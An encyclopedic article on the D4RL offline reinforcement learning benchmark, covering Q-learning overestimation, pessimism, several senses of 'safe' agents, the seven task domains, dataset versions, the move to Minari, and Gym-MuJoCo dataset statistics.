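# The D4RL benchmark for offline reinforcement learning and its use in comparing safe and unsafe agents

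## Learning from recorded data, and what "safe" means for such an agent

D4RL (Datasets for Deep Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning) is a collection of recorded datasets and simulators for testing agents that learn from a fixed dataset, without acting in the world while they learn. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) introduced it so that researchers could compare such agents on the same data and by the same rules. Some datasets record near-random control, some record skilled control, and some record a mixture. Researchers have also used D4RL to compare safe and unsafe agents, although its datasets contain rewards and no separate measure of harm.

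### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-maker, called the agent, with numerical rewards. In Hopper, one of the D4RL tasks, the agent controls a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward as fast as possible without falling over. At each time step, the robot is in some state, roughly a list of joint angles and speeds. The agent takes an action, which is a set of motor torques, and the simulator returns a new state and a reward. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a fall or a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode. Many algorithms multiply each reward by a discount factor, γ, slightly below 1, once for each time step of delay, so later rewards count for less.

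A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each state, and the aim of training is a policy with a high expected return. Many algorithms reach it through a value function. Q(s, a) is the return that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent with the correct Q for the best possible policy only has to take the highest-valued action in each state. Q-learning, a classic method, looks for values that satisfy an equation given by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field:

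Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the average, over possible next states s′, of max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over every action a′ available in the next state. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The algorithm starts with guessed values, computes the right-hand side for an observed step, moves the left-hand side towards it, and repeats this many times. In all but the smallest problems, a neural network estimates the values, and it also outputs values for states and actions it was not trained on.

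### Learning from a fixed dataset

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent acts, observes the result, updates its policy and acts again. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent does not act until training is over. The algorithm learns the best policy it can from a fixed set of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and the reward. Levine and colleagues give medical treatment as a case where this may be the only option, since hospitals hold long treatment histories but no clinician would let a half-trained policy treat patients.

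The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the dataset. It may be a person, a hand-written controller or another trained agent, and the learning algorithm often has no access to it. The data support is the set of states and actions that the dataset covers.

Behaviour cloning (BC), the simplest way to use such data, trains a policy by supervised learning to imitate the recorded actions. It ignores the rewards, so it copies bad actions along with good ones. It also suffers from distribution shift, the gap between the states and actions in the data and those that the learned policy meets. A small error can bring the robot into a posture that the dataset does not contain, where the policy has no examples to imitate and makes further errors. Levine and colleagues quote a theoretical result that, if a cloned policy errs with probability ε on the recorded states, the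 best general bound on its mistakes over H steps grows with H²ε. The bound would grow only with Hε if the learner could collect correct actions for the states it visits. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, these terms are 10 and 0.1.

To do better than the behaviour policy, an agent must sometimes act differently from it, so distribution shift is unavoidable. The learner has to estimate what would have happened if the recorded agent had done something else. In *Tackling Open Challenges in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker and Levine (2020) give the example of a maze. If no agent ever took a particular turn, the data cannot show whether that turn leads to the goal.

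### Why ordinary Q-learning fails offline

The trouble comes from the maximum in the Q-learning equation, which covers all possible actions, including those absent from the dataset. The network can only extrapolate values for these absent actions. Some of the extrapolated values will be too low and others too high, and the maximum selects the ones that are too high.

Suppose a walking robot can take a short step, take a long step or jump from its current state. The dataset contains 500 transitions from this state, none of which is a jump. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

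| Action | Times in the data | True value | Learned value | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short step | 400 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Long step | 100 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| Jump | 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |

The learned values for the two steps are nearly right, but the value for the jump is a bad extrapolation. Q-learning chooses the jump because its learned value of 8 is the highest, but the jump actually returns 2. The error also spreads to earlier states. For an action that earns a reward of 1 and leads to this state, with γ at 0.9, the algorithm computes a value of 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, when the correct value is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. Further training carries the overestimate back to still earlier states.

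An online agent would try the jump, fall, and lower its estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) point out in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that overestimates can even help an online agent, because they lead it to explore unfamiliar places. No jump will ever appear in a fixed dataset, so an offline agent's estimate stays too high.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much damage this does in practice. They trained agents offline in Hopper with DDPG, a standard algorithm of the time, on three datasets. The first held a million steps from an agent that acted with heavy random noise to give wide coverage. The second came from an agent that was still learning, and the offline agent trained alongside it with the same algorithm on the same transitions. The third came from a trained expert. In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that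 collected the data. The second case is the most informative because the two agents differed only in their starting networks and in which of them acted. On the expert data, the offline agent soon began choosing actions the expert had not taken, and its value estimates diverged.

More data of the same kind does not always help. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, in which an offline agent's return first rose and then fell sharply as training continued. The same happened with larger datasets, which is evidence against ordinary overfitting as the cause. This kind of failure can also occur without a neural network. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) describes a problem with one state and 1,000 actions, each of which gives a reward of either 0 or 1. The first action gives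 1 with probability 0.99 and appears 10,000 times in the data. The others give 1 with probability 0.01 and appear once each. At least one of these 999 bad actions almost certainly gave 1 on its single trial, so its average reward in the data is 1. A learner that picks the action with the highest average will therefore nearly always pick a bad one, despite ample evidence for the good one.

Newer algorithms have reduced the problem, but researchers are still working on it. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, is motivated by overestimation caused by distribution shift.

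### Pessimism

The usual remedy is pessimism, which means treating actions that the data do not cover as bad until shown otherwise. The last column of the table applies a simple version that subtracts 4/√n from the learned value, where n is the number of times the action appears, and gives an action with no data the lowest possible value, here 0. The long step, which is the best action, now ranks highest. A behaviour-cloned agent would copy the recorded proportions, four short steps to every long one, and average 5.2, compared with 6 for the pessimistic agent and 2 for plain Q-learning.

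Buckman and colleagues proved a general result that explains why this lopsided treatment helps. The loss from choosing by estimated value has a bound with two parts. One part is small as long as at least one good option is not seriously underestimated. The other is small only if no option is seriously overestimated, which is a much harder condition to meet when there are many options and little data. Underestimates are therefore less harmful, though they have the drawback that a good action that is rare in the data gets marked down too. The penalty also has to vary with the evidence, because subtracting the same amount from every action would leave their ranking unchanged.

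Algorithms implement pessimism either by keeping the learned policy near the behaviour policy or by lowering the value estimates of poorly covered actions. "Near" can mean choosing actions with similar frequencies, or only choosing actions within the support of the data. Levine and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dataset from a policy that acts uniformly at random. Matching its action frequencies would keep the learned policy close to random, while staying within the support would let it take the best action every time, because the data cover every action.

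Pessimistic learning differs most clearly from behaviour cloning on mixed data. When a dataset combines a few expert episodes with many random ones, cloning gets worse with every random episode added. A pessimistic learner can use the rewards to tell the two kinds of episode apart, and Buckman and colleagues argue that it would keep acting much like the expert.

### Four meanings of "safe"

Pessimism is a kind of caution, but a pessimistic agent is not necessarily safe in every sense of the word. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) called safety in reinforcement learning an "overloaded term" in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. Work on offline agents uses the term with at least four meanings.

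In the field known as safe reinforcement learning, "safe" usually means keeping a recorded cost under a limit. The cost is a second signal, separate from the reward, that counts violations, such as one unit for every step in which a robot exceeds a speed limit. The agent then faces a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), whose objective Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write as follows:

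maximise E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

Here τ is an episode produced by the policy, R(τ) is its return, C(τ) is its total cost, κ is the cost limit, and E is the average over episodes. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same objective. Because the limit applies to an average, it permits rare episodes with very high cost. With κ at 10, a policy that incurs no cost in nine of every ten episodes and a cost of 100 in the other is safe by this definition. Some researchers therefore impose the constraint in every state. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one such method produces safe policies under tight limits, but with low reward.

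In work on risk-averse agents, "safe" means avoiding rare but very bad outcomes. A common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst episodes, such as the worst 10%. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) compared agents driving a simulated car that occasionally received a large penalty for high speed. An agent trained to maximize average return accelerated as hard as it could and earned 79.8 on average, but only 15.6 in its worst 10% of episodes. A risk-averse agent kept its speed down and earned 48.0 on both measures. The test had no separate cost signal, and the penalty was part of the reward.

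A third usage equates safety with staying inside the data support, and so avoiding falls or crashes. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) proved in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves an implicit CMDP, in which the cost is 1 whenever the agent leaves the support and 0 otherwise. If the recorded robot never falls, an agent that remains among recorded states will not fall either, but if the dataset contains falls, staying in the support does not rule them out. The guarantee also concerns whole episodes rather than single actions. Where a recording stopped early, a recorded action can lead to a state with no recorded continuation, so a behaviour-cloned agent can leave the support even if it copies only recorded actions.

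Laroche and colleagues used "safe" in a different sense, to mean that a new policy does no worse than the policy that produced the data (the behaviour policy). They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return fall no more than a small margin ζ below the behaviour policy's. Their algorithm copies the behaviour policy's probabilities for any action with too few records in a given state, and optimises over the other actions. DDPG failed even this modest test in the Hopper experiments. Because the standard is relative, a new policy can meet it and still be reckless if the behaviour policy was reckless.

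An agent can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a walking robot might earn reward in proportion to its speed and learn offline from data recorded by a policy that runs at 3 metres per second and never falls. The agent learns the same gait, runs it slightly more smoothly and earns a little more. It stays upright within the recorded states and outperforms the behaviour policy, so it passes the third and fourth tests. But suppose there is also a speed limit of 2 metres per second, with a cost of 1 for each step above it and a cost limit of 25 per episode. Over 1,000 steps the agent incurs a cost of nearly 1,000, far above the limit. A slower agent, at 1.5 metres per second, would meet the cost limit, but it would earn only about half the recorded return and would have to leave the data support. In this case, pessimism discourages the slower gait that the speed limit requires.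 *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) accordingly sets separate limits on expected cost and on divergence from the behaviour policy.

A D4RL transition contains a reward but no cost, so nothing in the released data would mark the fast runner as unsafe. Liu and colleagues made this point when they built DSRL, a benchmark in D4RL's format with a cost recorded at every step. With D4RL as released, researchers can measure how long a robot stays up and compare its return with that of the behaviour policy. Tail outcomes are harder to study because, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, the suite does not explore environmental randomness in depth. Researchers cannot test compliance with a cost limit until someone defines a cost and adds it.

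## What the D4RL suite contains

Justin Fu, Aviral Kumar, Ofir Nachum, George Tucker and Sergey Levine released D4RL in 2020, while working at the University of California, Berkeley, and Google Brain. They list 42 tasks in seven domains, from a ball rolling through a maze to a car driving through a town. Each task pairs a fixed dataset, typically of about a million transitions, with a simulator for measuring the trained agent's return. Several tasks can share a simulator and differ only in their data, as the Hopper tasks do.

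### Why the field needed a new test

Before D4RL, researchers usually trained a reinforcement learning agent online in a familiar simulator, saved its experience at some stage of training, and tested whether an offline agent could use that data to do better. Real datasets rarely come from a single such agent. A hospital's records reflect the decisions of many doctors, and driving logs come from people with different destinations.

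Fu and colleagues also cite 2019 work by Yifan Wu, Tucker and Nachum, who found that results on the existing datasets did not distinguish simple baselines from newly proposed algorithms. Researchers had no agreed evaluation procedure, so scores from different papers were hard to compare. RL Unplugged, another benchmark from 2020, added tasks with difficult visual input, but its data still came from online training runs.

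D4RL uses simulated tasks because a new policy is hard to score from a fixed log, although data from real systems would have been more realistic. The policy will choose some actions that the log does not contain, so researchers have to run it in the real world, which few laboratories can do with a car, or estimate its return statistically from the log. Such estimation, called off-policy evaluation, was not reliable enough. Fu and colleagues cite a 2017 competition on placing advertisements, in which the estimates varied so much, despite an unusually large dataset, that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline.

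D4RL uses simulators that other researchers had already used widely, which limited its range of tasks. It leaves out recommender systems, for instance, because the available simulators relied on stylised models of users that the field had not evaluated thoroughly. Most of the tasks involve robots or traffic.

### The difficulties the datasets reproduce

Fu and colleagues selected datasets with properties that they expected to find in real applications and that cause trouble for learning algorithms.

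Narrow data cover few states and actions. Expert demonstrations are often narrow because experts seldom make the mistakes that would show a learner what to avoid. Data can also be biased. In an example from Fu and colleagues, doctors give a medicine only to very sick patients, few of whom survive, and send mildly sick patients home, where nearly all recover. A naive algorithm could learn that the medicine causes death, because the dataset has no untreated patients who were just as sick.

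Undirected data come from agents that were pursuing another goal or no particular goal. Someone training an assistant to book flights might start from logs of ordinary conversations. Few of these would be about flights, but parts of them could still be useful. Stitching means combining parts of different recordings to solve a task that no single recording solves.

In the standard example, one recorded robot walks from A to B and another walks from B to C. No robot walks from A to C, but an agent can learn that route by joining the two recordings. Q-learning can do this because its equation uses one transition at a time, whichever episode it came from. Suppose each leg takes three steps, arriving at C earns a reward of 1, all other steps earn 0, and γ is 0.9. The step into C has a value of 1, and the first step out of B has a value of 0.9² = 0.81. The step into B, which ends the other recording,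 has a value of 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 0.73. Two steps earlier, the first step out of A has a value of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

The recording that starts at A has a return of 0, so a method that imitated only the highest-return episodes would discard it, but Q-learning can still use it. A pessimistic agent can also take the stitched route, because every action on it appears in the data. Stitching does require the two recordings to share a state, or to contain states similar enough for the network to treat them alike.

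With sparse rewards, an agent receives a reward only when it succeeds, and it must work out which of many earlier actions contributed. An online agent must also explore to find the reward. A dataset that already contains successes removes the need to explore, so researchers can study credit assignment separately.

Suboptimal data contain no expert behaviour, so imitation alone cannot produce a good policy. Most earlier tests already had this property.

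Learning is also harder when the learner cannot represent the behaviour policy. Many algorithms assume that the recorded agent chose each action from its current state alone, but the controllers in the D4RL mazes also store the waypoint they are heading for. At the same junction, a controller may turn left on one visit and right on the next because its waypoint has changed, and the recorded state does not include the waypoint. Algorithms that estimate the probability of each recorded action can then produce errors. Partial observability causes similar errors, since a human driver may react to something that the agent's camera image does not show.

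### The seven domains

The table gives the dataset sizes that Fu and colleagues reported in 2020.

| Domain | Task | Source of the data | Dataset variants | Transitions per dataset | Main properties tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | Move a ball to a fixed goal | Route planner and a simple controller | umaze, medium, large | 1, 2 and 4 million | Stitching, behaviour policy with memory |
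| AntMaze | Walk a four-legged robot to a goal | The same planner, guiding a trained walking policy | umaze, umaze-diverse; play and diverse for the medium and large mazes | 1 million | Stitching, sparse rewards, behaviour policy with memory |
| Gym-MuJoCo | Make a simulated robot move forward | Reinforcement learning agents of varying skill | random, medium, medium-replay, medium-expert, expert | 1 million; 2 million for medium-expert; about 100,000 to 200,000 for medium-replay | Suboptimal data, narrow data |
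| Adroit | Twirl a pen, hammer a nail, open a door or move a ball with a robotic hand | People, an expert policy and an imitation policy | human, cloned, expert | 5,000 to 11,310 for human; 500,000 or 1 million for the others | Narrow data, sparse rewards, behaviour policy the learner cannot represent |
| FrankaKitchen | Arrange kitchen objects with a robotic arm | People | complete, partial, mixed | 3,680 for complete; 136,950 for the others | Stitching in a realistic setting |
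| Flow | Control automated cars to keep traffic moving | A model of human driving, or random accelerations | controller and random, each for a ring road and a merge | 1 million | Behaviour policy the learner cannot represent |
| CARLA | Drive a car using camera images | Hand-written driving controllers | lane, town | 100,000 and 2 million | Partial observability, stitching |

Maze2D is the simplest test of stitching. To generate the data, a planner picks a random goal and computes a list of waypoints, and a controller pushes the ball towards each one. When the ball reaches the goal, the planner picks another. At test time the goal is fixed, so the agent has to assemble the shortest route from parts of routes to other goals.

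AntMaze replaces the ball with a robot that has eight controllable joints, and it gives a reward only at the goal. In the basic umaze dataset, the robot walks from a fixed start to a specific goal. The "diverse" datasets use random starts and goals, while the "play" datasets use hand-picked ones. The larger mazes were difficult for the algorithms of 2020. On the medium maze with "play" data, eight of the nine offline methods that Fu and colleagues tested scored 0. The ninth, conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the value estimates of actions that the data covers poorly, scored 61.2 out of 100. To check that the harder tasks were solvable, Fu and colleagues plotted the recorded paths and confirmed that the robot had passed through every corridor several times.

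Gym-MuJoCo is named after Gym, a library of test environments, and MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Its main tasks use Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot. Fu and colleagues included these tasks because earlier work had used them heavily. The dataset variants differ in the skill of the agents that produced them. Medium-replay contains the experience of an agent still in training, and medium-expert combines data from mediocre and expert agents. Mixtures like medium-expert were new in D4RL.

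The Adroit hand has 24 degrees of freedom, and online agents rarely solve its tasks without help. For each task, the "human" dataset contains only 25 human demonstrations, recorded with motion capture. The "cloned" dataset represents the situation of a practitioner who has a few demonstrations and wants more data with little extra effort. To build it, Fu and colleagues trained an imitation policy on the demonstrations, ran it, and mixed its output in equal parts with the demonstrations. In *Minari*, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) ran six algorithms on current versions of the Adroit datasets. Behaviour cloning scored above 100, the level of the reference expert, on all four expert datasets, but no algorithm scored above 27.6 on the human and cloned data for the door, hammer and ball tasks.

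In FrankaKitchen, the arm has to bring several objects into a desired state, for example by opening the microwave and a sliding cabinet, moving the kettle and switching on the light. The "complete" recordings show all of these steps in order. The "partial" dataset contains many unrelated actions but also some full solutions, so an agent could succeed by imitating the right portions. No recording in the "mixed" dataset solves the whole task. Because the recorded paths are complicated, they may not meet exactly, and the agent then has to generalise to states between them.

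Of the tasks in D4RL, those in Flow and CARLA are the most like situations where an agent's mistakes could hurt people. The "controller" data in Flow come from the intelligent driver model, a hand-designed description of how people drive. In CARLA, the agent controls the throttle, steering and brake and sees only a 48-by-48-pixel image from the driver's position. The data for the lane task come from a controller with simple rules for staying in its lane and avoiding other cars. The controller for the town task also takes random turns at junctions.

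### What one record holds

The Farama Foundation, the non-profit that took over D4RL's maintenance, documents the data format in the project's README. A dataset consists of parallel arrays with one row for each time step. Each row contains the observation, action, reward and two flags, "terminals" and "timeouts", that mark the end of an episode. A dataset may also include an "infos" field with debugging information. For Q-learning, a helper function adds the next observation to each row.

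The terminal flag is true when an episode ends because of something that happened in the simulator, such as a fall. The timeout flag is true when the episode reaches its maximum length. The two endings mean different things for the value of the last action. A Q-learning program computes its target value as

target = r + γ × (1 − terminal) × max Q(s′, a′)

where "terminal" is 1 after a true ending and 0 otherwise. Suppose a walking robot earns a reward of 1 per step and γ is 0.99. If it could walk forever, its discounted return would be 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. When the robot falls, it can earn nothing more, and the target for the last action is 1. When time runs out in mid-stride, the target should be 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, because the robot was still walking well and only the recording stopped.

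A program that treats a timeout as a terminal state gives the last stride before it a value of 1, and the error spreads to earlier strides. Younis and colleagues store timeouts and terminal states separately for this reason. A program that ignores the terminal flag makes the opposite mistake and treats a fall as harmless.

In Hopper, the terminal flag is the closest thing in the data to a record of failure. A fall ends the episode and stops the reward, so an agent that seeks a high return has a reason to stay upright. The flag does not mark harm that lets the episode continue, such as exceeding a speed limit.

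The arrays store many episodes back to back, and a file can end partway through an episode. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) reports that its Maze2D files hold 999,869, 1,999,733 and 3,999,692 transitions after their unfinished final segments are removed.

### Versions of the datasets

D4RL dataset names end in a version number, as in hopper-medium-v2. The Gym-MuJoCo datasets exist in versions v0, v1 and v2. According to the README, the v2 release fixed "Hopper's performance" and the fields that store the simulator's positions and velocities. The medium-replay datasets also differ in size between the 2020 paper and v2:

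| Medium-replay dataset | Transitions in the 2020 paper | Transitions in v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 200,920 | 402,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 101,000 | 202,000 |
| Walker2d | 100,930 | 302,000 |

An agent that trains on the v2 data for Walker2d therefore has about three times as many transitions as one that trains on the original data with the same name. Papers have not always stated which version they used, which *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022) identifies as one cause of conflicting published results. *Transformer in Transformer as Backbone for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that Decision Transformer, an agent that predicts actions from a desired return, was tested on v2 but compared with published CQL scores from v0, so differences in the scores could come from the datasets as well as the algorithms.

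Version numbers also vary by domain. The 2026 experiments with the truncated Maze2D files used v2 for Gym-MuJoCo and AntMaze, v1 for Maze2D, and v0 for Adroit and FrankaKitchen. A paper described as using "D4RL v2" may therefore have used v2 for only some of its data.

### The move to Minari

The original datasets depend on old, unmaintained versions of Gym and of mujoco-py, the software that connected Python programs to MuJoCo. Farama began by rewriting the simulators. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2023) list new versions of the maze, hand and kitchen environments in January 2023, with a warning that their configuration was not identical to the originals. In May 2023, Farama Foundation's *Announcing Minari* (2023) introduced Minari, a library and public collection of offline datasets, and set out a plan to deprecate D4RL in its favour. Minari is still in active development, and Farama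 Foundation's *Release Notes* (2026) date version 0.6.0 to 13 November 2026.

Not all of D4RL's offline datasets have moved to Minari, although the D4RL README says they have. Younis and colleagues count 31 datasets in Minari's D4RL collection: six for AntMaze, eight for Point Maze (the successor to Maze2D), twelve for Adroit, three for FrankaKitchen and two for a small grid world. Flow and CARLA are missing from the collection. Farama chose not to maintain Flow because, according to the README, "it was never really used".

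The original Gym-MuJoCo datasets are missing from Minari too. Minari has a separate MuJoCo collection with the same robots, but Younis and colleagues trained new agents for it. Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo Hopper* page lists simple, medium and expert datasets, but no medium-replay or medium-expert datasets. The new experts' returns are 1.34 times those of D4RL's reference expert in HalfCheetah and 1.49 times in Walker2d, so a score of 100 represents a higher return in Minari than in D4RL.

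The datasets that did move have changed to different degrees. The human demonstrations of door opening still contain 25 episodes and 6,729 steps, according to Farama Foundation's *Human* page. Farama Foundation's *Cloned* page credits D4RL as the provider of the cloned door data, which suggests that Farama copied the old data. It may have had little choice, since D4RL's *Dataset Reproducibility Guide* has only "TODO" in place of instructions for making the cloned datasets.

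The partial kitchen dataset has grown from 136,950 steps to 156,560. Younis and colleagues swap the descriptions of the partial and mixed kitchen datasets, but Farama Foundation's *Partial* page matches the original definition. The difference in the AntMaze "play" data is more important. In D4RL, hand-picked locations distinguished "play" from "diverse", but version 1 of the medium dataset, described on Farama Foundation's *Medium-Play* page, has random starts and goals.

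Such changes affect scores. Behaviour cloning scored 0 on the medium "play" maze in the original tests and 36.7 in those of Younis and colleagues. Part of the gap may arise because Younis and colleagues report the best result from any point in training. But they also found that behaviour cloning generally does better on the regenerated AntMaze data than on the original data, which they attribute to a different maze implementation and new recordings. They warn against comparing Point Maze scores with published Maze2D scores, because the goal now varies and the reference returns are different.

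D4RL and Minari were both in use in 2026. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) chose Minari as the "actively maintained successor" and cautioned that some numbers might differ from earlier reports. Younis and colleagues, who maintain Minari, still call D4RL the default benchmark for offline reinforcement learning. Minari has no replacement for D4RL's medium-replay and medium-expert datasets, so comparisons on them still rely on the original release.

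## How the random, medium, medium-replay, medium-expert and expert datasets differ

For each Gym-MuJoCo robot, the D4RL datasets differ only in the agents that produced them, and the dataset names are a rough guide to those agents' skill. The "medium" data for Hopper, for example, include an episode that scores about as high as the reference expert does on average.

### The three robots

Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d all move in a vertical plane, so they can't move sideways. Hopper is a single leg with three motors, and its state has 11 numbers. Walker2d has a torso and two legs, with seven body parts and six motorised joints, according to *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023). HalfCheetah has six motors and nine body parts, including two paws. Walker2d and HalfCheetah each have a state of 17 numbers.

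At every step, the agent receives a reward for its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. In Hopper and Walker2d, it also receives a fixed bonus for each step that it stays upright.

An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. In Hopper and Walker2d, the simulator ends it sooner if the torso drops too low or tips too far, which counts as a fall. HalfCheetah has no such rule, so a cheetah that has landed on its back continues until step 1,000. Poor control slows the cheetah but doesn't shorten the episode.

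### Where the data come from

All the datasets except random come from agents trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns online. SAC trains the agent to earn a high return while keeping its actions varied. For each motor, the policy outputs the centre and width of a bell curve, and the agent draws the torque from roughly that curve. The agent stores each transition in a replay buffer and learns from samples of that buffer.

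To make a random dataset, Fu and colleagues gave a policy random initial weights, did not train it, and recorded about a million steps.

A medium dataset contains a million steps of behaviour from a SAC agent whose training was stopped early. The policy was frozen before recording began, so every episode comes from the same policy.

A medium-replay dataset contains everything in the replay buffer from the start of training until the policy reaches the medium level, including the agent's poor early attempts. Its size depends on how long the agent took to reach that level. *Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning* (2021) uses an older name for this dataset, "mixed", which is easy to confuse with medium-expert.

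An expert dataset holds a million steps from a fully trained SAC agent.

A medium-expert dataset combines equal amounts of expert and weaker data. Under the 2020 paper's definition, the weaker half can come from a partly trained policy or from uniformly random actions. For v2, *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists 3,213 episodes in Hopper's medium-expert dataset and 2,186 in its medium dataset. The difference, 1,027, equals the number of episodes in the expert dataset, so the medium-expert file is the medium and expert datasets joined together. Data from any two policies can be combined in the same way, including a safe one and an unsafe one.

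Later releases added a full-replay dataset, which also includes replay data collected after the agent passes the medium level. Lin, Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm on all six kinds of dataset in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026).

### Steps, episodes and returns

The medium-replay datasets grew in v2, so Hopper's medium-expert dataset now has about five times as many steps as its medium-replay dataset, down from ten times in the 2020 paper. The table below gives the v2 figures from *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023). The medium-expert rows combine the medium and expert figures.

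| Dataset (v2) | Steps | Episodes | Steps per episode | Average return | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 402,000 | 2,041 | 197 | 467 | 3,193 |
| Hopper medium | 999,906 | 2,186 | 457 | 1,422 | 3,222 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 1,999,400 | 3,213 | 622 | 2,090 | 3,759 |
| Hopper expert | 999,494 | 1,027 | 973 | 3,511 | 3,759 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 202,000 | 202 | 1,000 | 3,093 | 4,985 |
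| HalfCheetah medium | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,770 | 5,309 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 7,713 | 11,252 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,656 | 11,252 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 302,000 | 1,093 | 276 | 683 | 4,132 |
| Walker2d medium | 999,995 | 1,190 | 840 | 2,852 | 4,227 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 1,999,209 | 2,190 | 913 | 3,797 | 5,012 |
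| Walker2d expert | 999,214 | 1,000 | 999 | 4,921 | 5,012 |

Datasets with the same number of steps can contain different numbers of episodes. Hopper falls after 457 steps on average under the medium policy, but usually lasts almost the full 1,000 under the expert policy. A million steps therefore contain 2,186 medium episodes but only 1,027 expert ones. In the medium-expert dataset, the medium policy supplies half the steps but 68% of the episodes.

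Drawing single steps at random samples the two policies equally often, but drawing whole episodes samples the medium policy about twice as often as the expert policy. The average return per episode is 2,090, below the midpoint of 2,467 between the two policies' averages. In HalfCheetah, where no episode ends early, both methods give an even split.

The imbalance in episode counts is far greater with random data. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library that redistributes D4RL, lists 45,240 episodes for Hopper's v2 random dataset, or about 22 steps per episode. If someone combined it with the expert dataset, expert data would make up half the steps but about 2% of the episodes.

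Published descriptions of the medium level differ. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts it at about a third of the expert's performance, and the paper the table comes from puts it at about half. Based on the returns in the table, the medium policy earns 41% of the expert data's average in Hopper, 45% in HalfCheetah and 58% in Walker2d, so "a third" is too low for v2. The expert level also varies. In HalfCheetah, the reference expert that defines a score of 100 earned 12,135, more than the best episode in the expert dataset.

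Averages also hide how widely the returns vary. *Semi-Supervised Offline Reinforcement Learning with Action-Free Trajectories* (2022) shows that HalfCheetah's medium returns form a narrow bell curve. Hopper's medium returns run from 316 to 3,222, according to *Skill Decision Transformer* (2023). The reference expert for Hopper averaged 3,234, so the medium policy occasionally did about as well as the expert. *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) plots the returns for all three robots. In its plots, the medium-replay returns are widely spread, with many low values, and the medium-expert returns have two separate peaks.

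Even the average return depends on which episodes a researcher counts. *Skill Decision Transformer* lists 1,801 episodes in Hopper's medium-replay data, with an average return of 529, while the table above lists 2,041 episodes with an average of 467. The total returns differ by only about a thousand points, so the 240 missing episodes must have earned almost nothing. Leaving them out raises the average by 13%.

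### How the Hopper data changed between releases

TensorFlow's catalogue covers three releases of the Hopper data:

| Hopper dataset | Episodes in v0 | Episodes in v1 | Episodes in v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8,793 | 45,265 | 45,240 |
| Medium | 3,064 | 6,328 | 2,187 |
| Medium-replay | 1,250 | 1,151 | 2,041 |
| Medium-expert | 2,277 | 8,163 | 3,214 |
| Expert | 1,029 | 1,836 | 1,028 |

Given about a million steps per dataset, the v1 Hopper expert stayed upright for only about 545 steps on average. This is presumably the performance problem that v2 fixed.

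The v0 medium-expert count for Hopper is odd because it is smaller than the medium count alone. The v0 medium-expert file is 77.25 MiB, which is the sum of the expert file (64.10 MiB) and the medium-replay file (13.15 MiB), so the first release seems to have combined the expert data with the small medium-replay dataset instead of the medium dataset. That would give about 1.2 million steps, not the 2 million in the paper, with about five-sixths of them from the expert.

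If so, the original Hopper medium-expert task mostly tested how well an algorithm could imitate an expert. Behaviour cloning scored 111.9 on it in the 2020 tests, but 53 on the evenly split v2 dataset in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (Hong, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023). Fu and colleagues had also noticed that Hopper was an exception. On the other two robots, the algorithms of 2020 did about as well on medium-expert data as on medium data, despite the added expert episodes.

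### The trouble with averaging actions

The datasets also differ in how many policies generated them. Medium and expert data each come from one fixed policy, which a learner with the same kind of neural network can reproduce closely. Medium-expert data come from two separate policies, and medium-replay data come from a long sequence of gradually improving ones. Fu and colleagues include such mixtures among the behaviour policies that a learner may be unable to represent.

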